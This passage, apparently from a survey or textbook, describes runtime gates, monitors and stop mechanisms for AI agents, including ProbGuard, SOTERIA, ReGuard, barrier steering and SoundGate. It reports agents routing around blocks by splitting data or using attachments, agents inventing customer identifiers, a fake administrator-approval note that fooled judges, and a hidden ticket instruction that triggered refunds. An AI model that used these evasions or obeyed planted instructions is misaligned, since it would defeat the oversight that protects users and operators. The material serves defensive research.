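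ProbGuard reduces each moment of a run to a few yes-or-no facts and counts how often one combination of these facts follows another. In a household example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off at 184 recorded steps, and it turned the stove on next at 31 of them (17 percent). These estimates form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. A program uses the chain to calculate the probability that the robot will never reach an unsafe state, such as being away from a lit stove. If that probability is 0.86, below a threshold of 0.9, ProbGuard intervenes while the robot is still in the kitchen.

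The state can include a deadline as a countdown. If a car must start within ten seconds of a green light, the countdown begins at 100 and drops by one every tenth of a second, and reaching zero before the car starts counts as a violation.

In seven driving-simulator scenarios, ProbGuard's most lenient threshold raised no false alarms and gave between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds of warning. A hundredth of a second is useless, but stricter thresholds gave up to 38.66 seconds. The researchers learned each driving model from only 30 runs, far fewer than their statistical guarantee requires. For household agents, ProbGuard reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 percent while keeping 80 percent of the original task completion. A version that halted the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94 percent but completed fewer tasks. The milder version adds a warning to the model's prompt, which the model may ignore.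 ProbGuard can therefore help an agent avoid unsafe behaviour, but enforcing a hard limit still requires a gate that blocks the call.

### A daily limit on payments

Suppose an agent may pay each recipient at most 1,000 dollars a day. The gate keeps a running total $s_{k,w}$ for each recipient $k$ and day $w$, and allows a payment of $v$ if

$$s_{k,w} + v \le 1{,}000$$

On one day the agent proposes four payments to Bob:

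| Payment | Total so far | Total if paid | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 400 | allow |
| 500 | 400 | 900 | allow |
| 200 | 900 | 1,100 | block |
| 100 | 900 | 1,000 | allow |

The blocked payment doesn't count towards the total. If it did, the gate would have blocked the last payment too. If the agent can propose several payments at once, the gate must also add each amount to the total as soon as it approves the payment. Otherwise, two payments of 100 could both pass while the total is still 900.

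The three rule languages handle this limit differently. Progent's conditions apply only to the arguments of the current call, so a rule that the amount must not exceed 1,000 dollars would allow all four payments, which total 1,200 dollars. The policy model could lower the limit after each payment, but then the limit would depend on a language model doing the arithmetic correctly. An AgentSpec check can be a small program that adds up the transfers in the agent's record, but that record may omit payments from an earlier session that day. AGENT-C can query the bank's software for the day's total, if the bank offers such a query.

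Even a perfect implementation of the rule doesn't limit the total that the agent sends to different recipients. If an attacker persuades the agent to pay 1,000 dollars into each of ten accounts, the agent sends 10,000 dollars in one day without breaking the rule. The rule counts the accounts separately even if they all belong to the same person. A second rule that limits the day's total to 2,000 dollars would stop the third payment. Neither rule would stop an attacker from taking the daily maximum just before midnight and again just after.

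### Which rules a gate can enforce

Ray asks which rules even the best gate of this kind could enforce. The gate must be sound, meaning that the actions it lets through never break the rule. A gate that blocks everything would meet that requirement, so the gate must also be transparent, meaning that it changes nothing if the agent's proposals already comply.

Assume first that every check gives the right answer, for instance about who the recipient is. Ray proves that a gate can then enforce a rule if and only if the rule meets two conditions:

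- It is a safety property, so every violation happens at a definite moment.
- The gate's memory is sufficient to recognise which histories are still acceptable.

The payment limit meets both if the gate has a counter for each recipient and a reliable clock for determining the day. The gate tracks the history and blocks any payment that would make that history unacceptable.

The first condition is necessary because the gate can't enforce a rule such as "every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation." When the agent proposes a payment, the gate has to allow it, because a confirmation may follow and a transparent gate must not interfere with a compliant agent. If no confirmation ever comes, the agent has broken the rule and the gate can't reverse the payment. A system that could hold the payment until the agent proposed the confirmation would avoid this problem, but Ray's gate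 has to decide about each call immediately.

The theorem also implies that a block never adds a violation. After the gate refuses the 200 dollars, Bob's history is still 400 and 500, which was acceptable before. This result depends on how Ray defines a history, so it doesn't show that blocking is always safe. The model deletes every no-op from the history before checking it. It also leaves out how long a block takes, whether the agent notices it and what the agent tries next.

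Obligations with deadlines therefore fall outside the theorem. Suppose Bob is the landlord and the 200 dollars are the last part of the rent, due by midnight. After the gate blocks that payment, the history contains only the payments of 400 and 500 dollars. It is unchanged the next morning, when the rent is late, so the model cannot represent the missed deadline. If the history included clock ticks, as in the rules that Basin and colleagues studied, blocking the payment could lead directly to a violation, and no gate could block the tick that caused it.

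A gate can detect some unfinished obligations. If an AGENT-C rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, and the agent tries to finish with a file still open, AGENT-C marks the run as having ended in an error, but somebody still has to close the file.

Ray also examines whether a program can check a set of rules in advance, for example to find out whether the rules could ever block anything. No program can answer this in every case if the rule language has two counters that can be raised, lowered and tested for zero. Daily limits are easier to check because their totals only rise. Every total above 1,000 has the same effect under the rule, so a checker needs to consider only finitely many totals. It also needs to examine only one recipient, since the rule is the same for all of them.

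### When the check is a matter of judgement

Checking the payment limit takes only arithmetic, but enforcing a rule against emailing personal data to outsiders requires recognising personal data. A gate can have a language model score each email for personal data from 0 to 1, and block any email that scores at or above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, an email with a customer's medical history that scores 0.6 is sent. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 blocks that email, but also blocks a harmless newsletter that scores 0.55. With a lower threshold, the gate misses fewer violations but blocks more harmless emails.

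For any given miss rate, a judge's scores limit how low the rate of false blocks can go. Better information can lower that limit if the judge can use it. Ray made 123 pairs of cases in which the tool call was the same, but the instruction came from the user in one case and from untrusted text in the other. When the source was included, a judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call a higher score in 116 pairs. A judge with 3 billion did so in only 15 and gave equal scores in the rest.

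Designers can set the threshold by conformal calibration, a statistical method that needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed. They collect $n$ emails that are known to violate the rule, have the judge score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a target miss rate $\tau$, the threshold is the score in position

$$k = \lfloor (n+1)\,\tau \rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 99 known violations and a target of 5 percent, $k = 100 \times 0.05 = 5$, so the gate blocks everything that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest violation.

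This works because a new violation is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, provided it comes from the same kind of situation as the other 99. The gate misses the violation only if it lands in one of the five lowest places, a 5 percent chance. The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set of 99 may give a somewhat higher or lower miss rate.

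With only 10 known violations, $k$ is 0.55 rounded down, or zero. Even a threshold at the lowest known score would miss a new violation about 9 percent of the time (one in eleven), so the method can only meet a 5 percent target by blocking everything. Meeting that target any other way takes at least 19 known violations. Ray calibrated 23 judges on AgentDojo, which had 35 violations. Splitting these in half left only 17 or 18 for setting the threshold, so every judge had to block everything at a 5 percent target.

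Calibration also doesn't limit false blocks. At a 10 percent target, one of the judges, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1 percent of the violations but blocked 78 percent of the harmless requests. On a smaller set of 60 tool calls, where violations were easier to recognise, another judge met the same target with 3 percent false blocks.

Long tasks need much more data. If an agent has 20 chances to break the rule and the designer wants at most a 5 percent risk for the whole task, the simplest method divides that risk by 20, allowing a miss rate of 0.25 percent per step. Meeting that limit requires at least 399 known violations. Calibrating on whole recorded tasks avoids the division, but the recorded tasks must resemble future ones.

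An attacker can easily break that resemblance. Ray left the underlying requests unchanged but gave the judges text with a short added note claiming an administrator's approval. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the miss rates of 8 of the 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. This trick would not work on the payment limit, which does not depend on claims of approval in the text.

### When a block changes what the agent tries next

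Even without an attacker, running the gate can make its calibration unreliable. Suppose the designers collected their 99 violations from an agent that ran without a gate, so every example is a first attempt. Once the gate is running, it blocks an email that contains a customer's address, and the agent tries again with the address in an attachment or spread over two messages. The 5 percent figure doesn't apply to these second attempts, because the calibration set contains nothing like them and they may score much lower.

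Ray describes two systems whose judges have the same error rates and whose agents behave identically without a gate. After a block, one agent stops safely, while the other may propose a new violation. The second agent needs a much stricter gate, but no amount of data from ungated runs can show which agent a system has.

Ray also ran an agent on AgentDojo with and without a gate in 949 episodes each. A gate that used a small judge reduced successful attacks from 4.7 to 0.4 percent, but it blocked 78 percent of all calls, and the agent completed fewer tasks. In a separate set of 389 paired runs, a more selective gate prevented 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, while 22 other attacks succeeded only with the gate. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the same agent can behave differently from run to run. But the results show that counting the attacks a gate blocks can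 greatly overstate its benefit.

Designers therefore have to test the agent with the gate running, and retest it whenever they change the threshold, because a different threshold leads to different retries. A gate can also block fewer harmless proposals at the same level of risk if it keeps a record of what it has blocked. Ray calculated this effect exactly for a small model in which a blocked agent makes one more proposal. With the risk of a violation limited to 5 percent, a gate that stored the first score and its own decision blocked 0.55 harmless proposals per task on average. A gate that used only the current score and the step number blocked 0.86, and one with a single fixed threshold blocked 1.14.

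## What happens after an action is blocked

When a gate rejects a tool call, the user's task is still unfinished. The agent may find a permitted way to complete it, try another forbidden one or give up. Researchers can't tell which of these happened from the number of blocked calls, so they also measure the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a rule. If an agent completes 40 of 100 tasks and breaks a rule in 15 of those 40, its success rate is 40 percent and its safe success rate is 25 percent.

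### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, March 2026) reported that a verifier could intercept up to 94 percent of an agent's non-compliant actions, but the agent safely completed fewer than 5 percent of its tasks in most settings. The "tax" is the extra conversation and computing that such checks require.

The experiment ran two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks from τ-bench, the customer service simulation on which Kamath and colleagues tested AGENT-C. Each model was tested in three set-ups. In the first, the model's tool calls ran immediately. In the second, the same model also acted as a planner, which chose the next step, and as a verifier, which judged each proposed call. The third added the airline's or shop's rules to the verifier's prompt. When the verifier rejected a call, the agent received the reason and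 could revise its proposal. After three rejections in one turn, the last proposal ran anyway. This happened in only 28 runs, one of which succeeded.

| Model and tasks | No verifier: completed | No verifier: completed safely | Verifier with rules: completed | Verifier with rules: completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
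| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, and adding one left it unchanged or raised it slightly, so blocking can't be the reason it was so low.

The main reason was that the models invented identifiers. In one run without a verifier, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but hesitated to share personal details. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the simulated shop accepted this, and the agent completed the task. Such inventions made up more than 93 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's safety failures in the shop. A verifier probably wouldn't have stopped the "John Doe" lookup, because its prompt required it to approve every call that searches for a customer. The 94 percent interception rate for the same model in the same shop therefore probably leaves out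 most of the inventions.

Sah and colleagues propose a "strict grounding gate", a program that rejects any identifier not returned by an earlier tool call. The gate would also need to accept details the customer typed, or the agent could never look anyone up.

One of the paper's examples of a safe recovery seems to conflict with its safety figures. In the example, GPT-OSS-20B tries to refund a nonrefundable ticket. The verifier blocks the refund, and the agent explains the policy and transfers the customer to a person. But the reported safe success rate for this model on airline tasks with this verifier is 0.0 percent. Either the example comes from outside the reported runs, or the program that audited the runs counted something in it as a violation. If the audit was too strict, the true safe success rates were higher than reported.

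The models' small size explains much of the result. Both models completed fewer than 30 percent of their tasks even when violations didn't count, so their safe success rates couldn't be higher than that. Short turn limits explain less. GPT-OSS-20B had 15 turns per task. In a separate test on the shop tasks, doubling the limit to 30 raised its success rate from 3.2 to 5.2 percent, and raising it further, up to 80, brought no more improvement. GLM-4-9B had 30 turns, and the extra turns helped on the airline tasks, where without a verifier it completed 17.3 percent within 15 turns and 28.7 percent within 30.

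Stronger models with better gates do much better on the same benchmark. AGENT-C roughly doubled the safe success of a 32-billion-parameter model in the shop. Dantas and colleagues report that with GPT-5, AGENT-C raised the share of compliant runs from 83.7 to 100 percent and task completion from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. The stronger model isn't the only difference, because AGENT-C's verdicts come from a solver.

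There is also little evidence that a block by itself ruins a task. Sah and colleagues report that recovery in the shop was close to zero, but for GPT-OSS-20B this figure is based on three safety rejections. They also grouped all 1,980 runs that used a verifier by whether they had rejections, tool errors, both or neither. The agent completed the task in 21.3 percent of runs with neither, 18.7 percent with only rejections, 13.1 percent with only tool errors and 7.7 percent with both. These figures include unsafe successes. Harder tasks may also lead to more rejections, so the blocks may not have caused the small drop from 21.3 to 18.7 percent.

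The set-ups with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. For GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks, the average rose from about 32,500 to 90,100 tokens per task. The planner accounts for part of the increase, but every set-up with a verifier also had a planner, so the verifier's own share is unknown.

In their systematic review, Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence for the verifier tax as "Very Low", the lowest of four grades in GRADE, a rating system for evidence. Their reasons are the study's limitations, its narrow domain and the lack of a second study. They rated the claim that enforcement reduces safe success, but the original results don't show such a reduction. The review also cites a benchmark on which the best agent completed fewer than 40 percent of tasks while obeying every safety constraint. This shows how hard safe completion is, but it doesn't measure the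 effect of a block, because no gate was blocking the agent's actions.

Dantas and colleagues also offer an untested hypothesis about how blocking could make an agent worse. A model may have seen few refusals in training, so a record that contains one is unfamiliar, and a mistake in an unfamiliar situation can lead to an even less familiar one. If the model makes mistakes at a rate of $\varepsilon$ per step, the total over $T$ steps grows in proportion to $T\varepsilon$ when mistakes don't compound. When they do, it can grow in proportion to $T^2\varepsilon$, so doubling the length of a task could quadruple the mistakes. The data from τ-bench offer little support for this hypothesis, because more than 95 percent of the 2,414 series of rejections ended after a single rejection.

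### Checking the plan before the first call

An agent can leave a task in a bad state even though a gate approved every action it has taken. Suppose a customer wants to move to a later flight. The agent books the new flight and then tries to cancel the old reservation, but the gate refuses because the customer has already flown part of it. The customer now has two bookings. If the agent had checked the whole plan first, it would not have booked the new flight.

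He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, present a system that makes such a check and then uses the plan to guide the agent after a block. For a request to cancel a reservation, it works as follows:

1. Before the system goes into service, a language model translates the airline's policy and the tool descriptions into formal rules, and people check them clause by clause. This took a few hours for each benchmark and produced between 24 and 41 rules.
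2. When the request arrives, the model writes a plan in the form of a flowchart. The agent will look up the reservation, calculate how long ago the customer booked, cancel if it was no more than 24 hours ago and otherwise refuse.
3. Dafny, a program that proves properties of code, examines every path through the flowchart. It finds that the plan never checks whether the customer has already flown, although the policy requires this. The model receives the error and repairs the plan, with up to eight retries.
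4. The agent starts work with the plan as a list of remaining steps. If the booking turns out to be 26 hours old, the branch that leads to cancellation disappears from the list.
5. A monitor checks every call against the rules. If the agent tries to cancel before it has checked for flown flights, the monitor blocks the call, and the list shows the missing check as the next step.

Dafny also checks that every call has valid inputs and that the agent can't get stuck halfway through the plan. If some rules remain unproved after the last retry, the agent uses the best plan so far, with warnings about those rules, which the monitor still enforces.

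The agent may depart from the plan as long as it doesn't break any rules. A strict mode allows only the steps in the plan, but it can block harmless requests. For instance, if the customer also asks about a second reservation, strict mode rejects the lookup because it isn't in the cancellation plan.

Checking a plan also helps with obligations, which a gate that checks each call separately can't enforce. One rule in the tests requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. Soteria can reject any plan with a path that ends without this step, and every path ends because plans may not contain loops. The agent could still skip the step while carrying out the plan, so Soteria also checks for unfulfilled obligations when the task is finished.

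He and colleagues report that Soteria achieved 1.7 times the average task success rate of the best alternatives. They tested it with four models on 207 tasks: airline and shop tasks from a newer version of τ-bench, and 43 longer tasks with files and documents from a benchmark called Toolathlon. The alternatives were an unguarded agent, AgentSpec and two other guards. For each model and benchmark, the comparison uses whichever alternative did best. It counts a task only if the agent broke no rule, which makes a large difference:

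| Tasks | Soteria | Best alternative, no rule broken | Best alternative, violations allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 70.0% | 43.0% | 61.0% |
| Shop | 56.8% | 34.2% | 40.6% |
| Toolathlon | 14.0% | 5.2% | 19.8% |
| Average | 46.9% | 27.5% | 40.4% |

The factor of 1.7 is 46.9 divided by 27.5, and it falls to 1.16 if violations are allowed. Most of Soteria's advantage therefore comes from following the rules, and its monitor enforces the same rules that the researchers used to count violations. The comparison didn't include AGENT-C, which also blocks every call that would violate its rules, so it doesn't show that Soteria is better than another strict gate.

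The plan can still be very useful. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 53.5 percent of the shop tasks without a guard and 90.4 percent with Soteria. On Toolathlon, however, it completed 13 of the 43 tasks without a guard and 8 with Soteria. It completed 5 of those 13 without breaking a rule.

He and colleagues also added the parts of Soteria one at a time on the airline tasks. With an unchecked plan and no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini had a safe success rate of 44 percent and Gemini 3 Flash 32 percent. Checking the plans and building them from reusable parts raised these rates to 50 and 38 percent, and adding the monitor raised them to 60 and 62 percent. Blocking therefore produced most of the gain, and it didn't reduce the number of tasks that either model completed. This is further evidence against the claim that enforcement reduces safe success. Soteria's most distinctive idea is that the plan helps an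 agent recover from a block, but the researchers didn't test the monitor without a plan, so we can't tell from their results how much the plan helps.

Soteria also raised costs on the airline tasks, to between 1.7 and 6.7 times those of an unguarded agent, depending on the model, because it writes a new plan after each message from the customer. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough for the whole task, it cost less than the unguarded agent with all four models.

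### Replacing the rejected action

After a block, Soteria's agent must choose its next action, whereas ReGuard, the guard that Pandya and colleagues built, chooses one itself. ReGuard applies the three-part safety filter from control engineering to an agent that reads and writes text.

It starts from a failure margin defined by outcomes. For a shopping agent with a budget of 50 dollars, the margin is the budget minus the cart's total, whatever the agent writes. In the test, the agent could remove at most five items before checkout. Suppose a cart holds six items at 20 dollars and four at 5 dollars, a total of 140. If the agent removes five of the expensive items, the total falls to 40 dollars. If it removes a cheap item first, the lowest total it can reach is 55 dollars, so failure is already inevitable. A guard that judges one action at a time would probably have approved that first step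 because it reduced the total.

ReGuard therefore estimates the value function, here the best margin that the agent can still secure. A small language model with one billion parameters learns this function by reinforcement learning in a simulator. After each action, training moves the estimate towards

$$Q(z,a) = (1-\gamma)\, g(s') + \gamma \min\{\, g(s'),\ \max_{a'} Q(z',a') \,\}$$

In this formula, $z$ is the text the model has read, $a$ is the action, $s'$ is the resulting state and $z'$ is the text describing that state. The margin $g$ comes from the simulator. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the formula is almost the same as the recursion for the car and the wall, but each update also mixes in a little of the present margin, which makes the learning converge. During use, ReGuard needs only the text. It allows a proposed action if the action's value is positive, and otherwise replaces it with the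 action that has the highest value.

The main test used a simulated car that travels at constant speed and has to steer around two obstacles. When ReGuard steered the whole way, the car reached the goal in 77.3 percent of runs. With a similar guard that received the car's exact position and heading rather than a text description, it reached the goal in 85.2 percent, so working from text lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points.

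ReGuard was much weaker at recognising danger. It accepted 99 percent of the actions from which its own recovery policy could still save the car, but rejected only 56 percent of those from which the policy couldn't. It accepted the rest because it overestimated its ability to recover. For a safety filter, accepting an unsafe action is a worse error than rejecting a safe one. Pandya and colleagues don't claim a formal guarantee. A designer could make ReGuard also reject actions with small positive values, but it would then intervene unnecessarily more often.

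In another test, several guards supervised a language model that steered the car. ReGuard led to the highest success rate, but a guard that could only stop the run had the lowest failure rate. This stop-only guard was a classifier modelled on Llama Guard, which Meta developed to detect unsafe text. When it rejected an action, the simulation ended, and the run counted as neither a crash nor a success. The simulated car has no brakes, so without this rule it would have kept moving towards the obstacle. The car reached its goal no more often with the stop-only guard than without a guard.

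The researchers then gave the stop-only guard a recovery policy to use instead of stopping. Success barely improved, even though one of the policies they tried had reached the goal in 81.9 percent of runs when it steered from the start. The classifier had learned only whether the next step would cause a crash, so it raised the alarm when the car no longer had room to turn. A monitor has to raise the alarm early enough for its fallback to work, and ReGuard learns this timing by training the monitor and fallback together.

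The shopping test, which used only eight starting carts, is much weaker evidence. ReGuard stayed within budget in seven of them, and so did GPT-4o without special training. The small model on which ReGuard is based stayed within budget in five before training, so training improved the result by only two carts.

ReGuard can also act by advising a person. In a third test, another language model played the driver. The researchers supplied the correct manoeuvre, and ReGuard only had to phrase the advice and decide when to give it. The share of successful trips rose from 44.9 to 64.2 percent. With a driver who listened only to urgent warnings, it rose from 26.4 to 41.6 percent, and ReGuard learned to stress the danger and write the manoeuvre in capital letters. ReGuard intervened in well over half of all steps, and human drivers would probably start to ignore so many warnings.

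The method also needs a reliable simulator and a failure set that doesn't change after training. A shopping cart or a simple road meets these requirements, but a company's email doesn't.

### Barriers on a model's hidden states

Other researchers apply barrier functions inside the language model. For each token, the model calculates a hidden state, a long list of numbers that summarises the text so far and helps determine the next token. If harmful and harmless answers produce different hidden states, a program can learn a boundary between them and move the hidden state back when it crosses to the harmful side.

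BarrierSteer, which Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, describe, learns a function $b$ that should be positive for safe hidden states and negative for unsafe ones. When the current state $x_t$ is on the unsafe side, the program looks for the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \lVert u - (x_t - x_{t-1}) \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla b(x_t)\cdot u + \alpha\, b(x_t) \ge 0$$

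BarrierSteer then replaces $x_t$ with $x_{t-1} + u^*$, and the model continues from there. This is the same minimal correction that kept the drone behind its virtual fence, applied here to the model's internal numbers. Because the solution has an explicit formula, steering is 58 to 79 times faster than with the most similar earlier method. In tests with four model families and ten kinds of attack, BarrierSteer substantially reduced the share of attacks that produced harmful text.

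The boundary's accuracy depends on the examples used to learn it. People or classifiers label whole answers as safe or unsafe, and training applies that label to every token, so even a harmless opening such as "Here is a list" is labeled unsafe if the answer is. Tran and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only if the learned barrier captures the intended meaning of safety.

An ordinary barrier also lets the model come arbitrarily close to the boundary. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, address this with a barrier Lyapunov function. Let $c$ be the distance between a toxicity score and its limit, and let $\varepsilon$ be the distance that the designer wants to keep. One of their functions is

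$$V(c) = \log\frac{c}{c-\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $V$ is 0.41 at a distance of 0.3 and 2.4 at 0.11, and grows without limit as the distance approaches 0.1. The filter keeps $V$ bounded, so the distance can't shrink to 0.1.

Singh and colleagues tested this in 150 trials on a toy model that processes two tokens. The median closest approach to the limit was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an earlier barrier method. In two trials (1.3 percent), the distance still fell below 0.1. The proof assumes that the filter corrects the model continuously, but a program corrects it in steps, which may explain the two failures. The proof also omits basic features of real language models, such as the random choice of the next token. Singh and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to the idealised model and its toxicity score.

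Even a perfect barrier of this kind would guarantee only that a hidden state stays on one side of a boundary. Suppose an agent writes a command that deletes a table of orders, which is harmless in a test database but disastrous in the live one. If nothing the model has read shows which database it is connected to, its hidden state is the same in both cases, and no boundary can separate them. ReGuard also sees only text, so it could not tell the two cases apart either. But its training at least rewards it for avoiding bad outcomes, while the two barrier methods learn from judgements about text. To protect the orders, a gate should check which database the agent is connected to before the command runs.

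### When a block is a safe default

Researchers seem to disagree about whether a system can safely respond to a dangerous action by blocking it. Ray proves that a block never adds a violation. Ray and colleagues treat a refusal as an acceptable result because their plan for cancelling a reservation only has to leave it either properly cancelled or unchanged. Pandya and colleagues object that an agent that refuses to steer can cause a crash. Dantas and colleagues warn that a blocked agent will look for another way around the check instead of failing gracefully.

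The first three concern different environments. In the airline benchmark, the database changes only when a tool changes it, so $f(s, \text{no-op}) = s$ and a refusal leaves the state unchanged. The simulated car moves at constant speed, so doing nothing brings it closer to the obstacle. Each result is right for its own environment but doesn't carry over to the other.

After a block, the agent may propose a workaround. If the gate checks the workaround as well as it checked the first action, the workaround fails and the agent only wastes time. If the gate has a gap, such as a verifier that approves every customer lookup, the block may lead the agent to exploit it. This may explain some of the attacks in Ray's experiments that succeeded only when a gate was in place.

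Many real tasks fall between the database and the car. Even the airline's policy has a time limit, because customers can cancel only within 24 hours of booking. Suppose a customer asks to cancel with five minutes left, and the monitor blocks the cancellation because the agent hasn't checked for flown flights. If the agent checks and tries again within a minute, the block does no harm. If it has to wait an hour for an employee's approval, the customer loses the right to cancel, even though the agent has done nothing and the reservation hasn't changed.

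For each action that a gate might reject, a designer can therefore compare how long the situation stays acceptable if nothing happens with how long the agent needs to find and carry out a permitted alternative. A block is a reasonable default if the first period is clearly longer. It rarely is for the car, so the gate needs a steering command ready. For the late cancellation, the prepared action could be recording the time of the request, so that the airline can still honour it once an employee approves it.

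## Stopping a software agent that is already running

When a gate blocks one tool call, the agent carries on with its task, but a person may want to halt the whole run, for instance because the agent has misunderstood the request. Agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build harnesses, can pause a run until somebody approves an action, cancel the run, or end it after a time limit. In many frameworks, some actions still go through after the run is supposed to have stopped. Even a stop that works perfectly can leave a task half done. For example, the agent may have charged a customer but not yet placed the order.

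### What a stop has to guarantee

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, breaks the everyday meaning of "stop" into four guarantees:

- While a run waits for approval, none of its actions that need approval take effect.
- An action that somebody has rejected never takes effect.
- Resuming a run doesn't repeat an action that has already taken effect.
- Once the framework has reported a cancellation or a timeout, nothing more from that run takes effect.

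An action takes effect when the tool can no longer take it back by itself, such as when a mail server accepts an email. The agent may keep computing after a stop as long as no further action takes effect. All four guarantees are safety properties. They don't require that anyone decide about a waiting action or that the stopped run leave things in good order.

No framework formally guarantees all this. Khan infers the guarantees from the names of the controls and the frameworks' documentation. For example, according to the documentation of LangGraph, a widely used framework, developers can "pause graph execution", and the graph is the whole workflow.

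### Actions that slip through a pause

Suppose a support agent decides to refund a customer and email her that the money is on its way. It issues both calls in the same turn, and the framework runs them in parallel. The refund needs a manager's approval, so the framework pauses that branch, but the other branch still sends the email. When the manager rejects the refund, the customer has already been told it is coming.

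Khan tested how six frameworks handle the calls they receive, so the small test programs needed no language model. Five of the six can pause for approval before an action, but in all five a parallel action took effect during the pause. The sixth, CrewAI, lets a person review an action only after it has happened.

| Framework | Parallel action during the pause | Effect repeated on resuming | Effect after cancellation | Effect after timeout |
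|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| LangGraph.js | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | yes | no | yes | no |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | yes | no | yes | yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | yes | no | yes | no |
| CrewAI | no approval gate | not tested | yes | no, but it reported the timeout late |

The two versions of LangGraph repeat effects because they restart an interrupted step from its beginning. If a step charges a card and then pauses for approval, it charges the card again once the approval arrives. In the Python frameworks, cancellation failed when a tool ran in a separate thread. The framework stopped waiting for the thread but didn't end it, so the tool finished its work a moment later.

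Developers can avoid some of these failures. Three frameworks keep the results of completed steps and don't run them again. OpenAI's refuses to put a time limit on a tool that it can't interrupt. The pause is harder to fix. Khan also tested Temporal, an engine that records every completed step so that a workflow can survive a crash. It didn't repeat effects, but a parallel action still went through while the workflow waited for approval. (Temporal's documentation doesn't suggest otherwise.)

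A faster manager couldn't stop the parallel action, because it takes effect before the framework returns control to anyone who could reject it. Placing the action after the approval request on the same branch can prevent this. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 363 actions placed there waited, while all 577 that ran in the same step as the request took effect during the pause.

### How often models trigger the gap

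A parallel action can take effect during a pause only if the model issues calls in parallel. Khan connected four language models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks chosen because they tend to produce such calls. In 215 of 1,200 runs, an action took effect during the pause. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and DeepSeek's model for none. The action went through every time a model issued its calls together, so the counts differed because some models did this more often than others. The test workflow put the approval request and the consequential action on separate branches. Placing the action after the approval request on the same branch would have avoided the problem.

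The gap rarely showed on ordinary tasks. Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o and Claude used tools on τ-bench, the airline and shop simulation. The models often looked up several things at once but usually made changes one at a time. None of the 71 turns that included a change also included a lookup. GPT-4o issued two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 turns that included a change, while Claude never did.

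This caution depends on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each consisted of two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, the model issued both actions at once in all 500 runs. An attacker can also cause a model to issue actions together. In another test, a support ticket contained a hidden instruction to issue a refund, and GPT-4o issued the refund alongside harmless lookups in 95 of 100 runs. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may behave differently, so a developer who relies on a model working step by step would have to check for that habit again with every new model.

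### A gate outside the framework

Khan argues that if a framework runs branches in parallel and an approval pauses only its own branch, the framework has three options. It can make all the other branches' effects wait, which gives up much of the benefit of running them in parallel. It can let some of those effects happen without waiting. Or it can have a component outside its schedule check each effect before it happens.

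Khan's repair, SoundGate, takes the last option. It is a separate program, and each tool asks it for permission immediately before acting. The request names the run and carries a key that identifies the action, such as "refund for order 4471". The gate then goes through these rules in order:

1. If somebody has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
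3. If somebody has rejected this action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until somebody decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The framework still runs its branches in parallel, but a tool that reaches the gate during a pause has to wait. When Khan repeated the 1,200 runs with the gate in place, no action got past it. The gate holds only actions that somebody has marked as needing approval, so it would still let the support agent's email out unless the developer had marked emails too.

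The gate adds little delay. In 20 τ-bench shop conversations, it added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each change, while a whole conversation took 30 to 40 seconds. It released all 20 legitimate changes. The delay is about 10 milliseconds if the gate must also write each decision to disk before answering, so that the decision survives a crash. Khan proved the rules correct for a model of the gate and compared the real program with this model over 12 million random operations. Such checks exposed two bugs during development, one of which could have released the same action twice.

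All of this depends on complete mediation, which means that every tool call must pass through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect one tool to the gate, that tool acts without permission and nobody notices. Khan also configured the operating system to block every network connection from the tools except the one to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time somebody uses it. Tools that act through shared files need a separate restriction.

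The gate also fails closed, so a tool that can't reach it must not act. If the manager never answers, the held action waits indefinitely unless the developer adds a timer that rejects it after a set time. Automatic rejection suits a refund that can wait, but would be a bad default for rent due at midnight.

### Payment captured, order not yet placed

Suppose an office's agent is buying a printer for 300 dollars. The shop's software takes the payment in one call and the order in another. An employee presses "cancel" after the payment has gone through but before the agent has placed the order. A gate like Khan's refuses the order, as it should, and all four guarantees hold, but the office has paid for a printer it won't receive.

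| Response | Money | Printer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | paid | not ordered | unsafe until somebody sorts it out |
| Finish the purchase, then stop | paid | ordered | safe if the office wants this printer |
| Restore the agent's earlier state | paid | not ordered | unsafe, and the agent may pay again |
| Refund the payment | returned | not ordered | safe once the refund has arrived |

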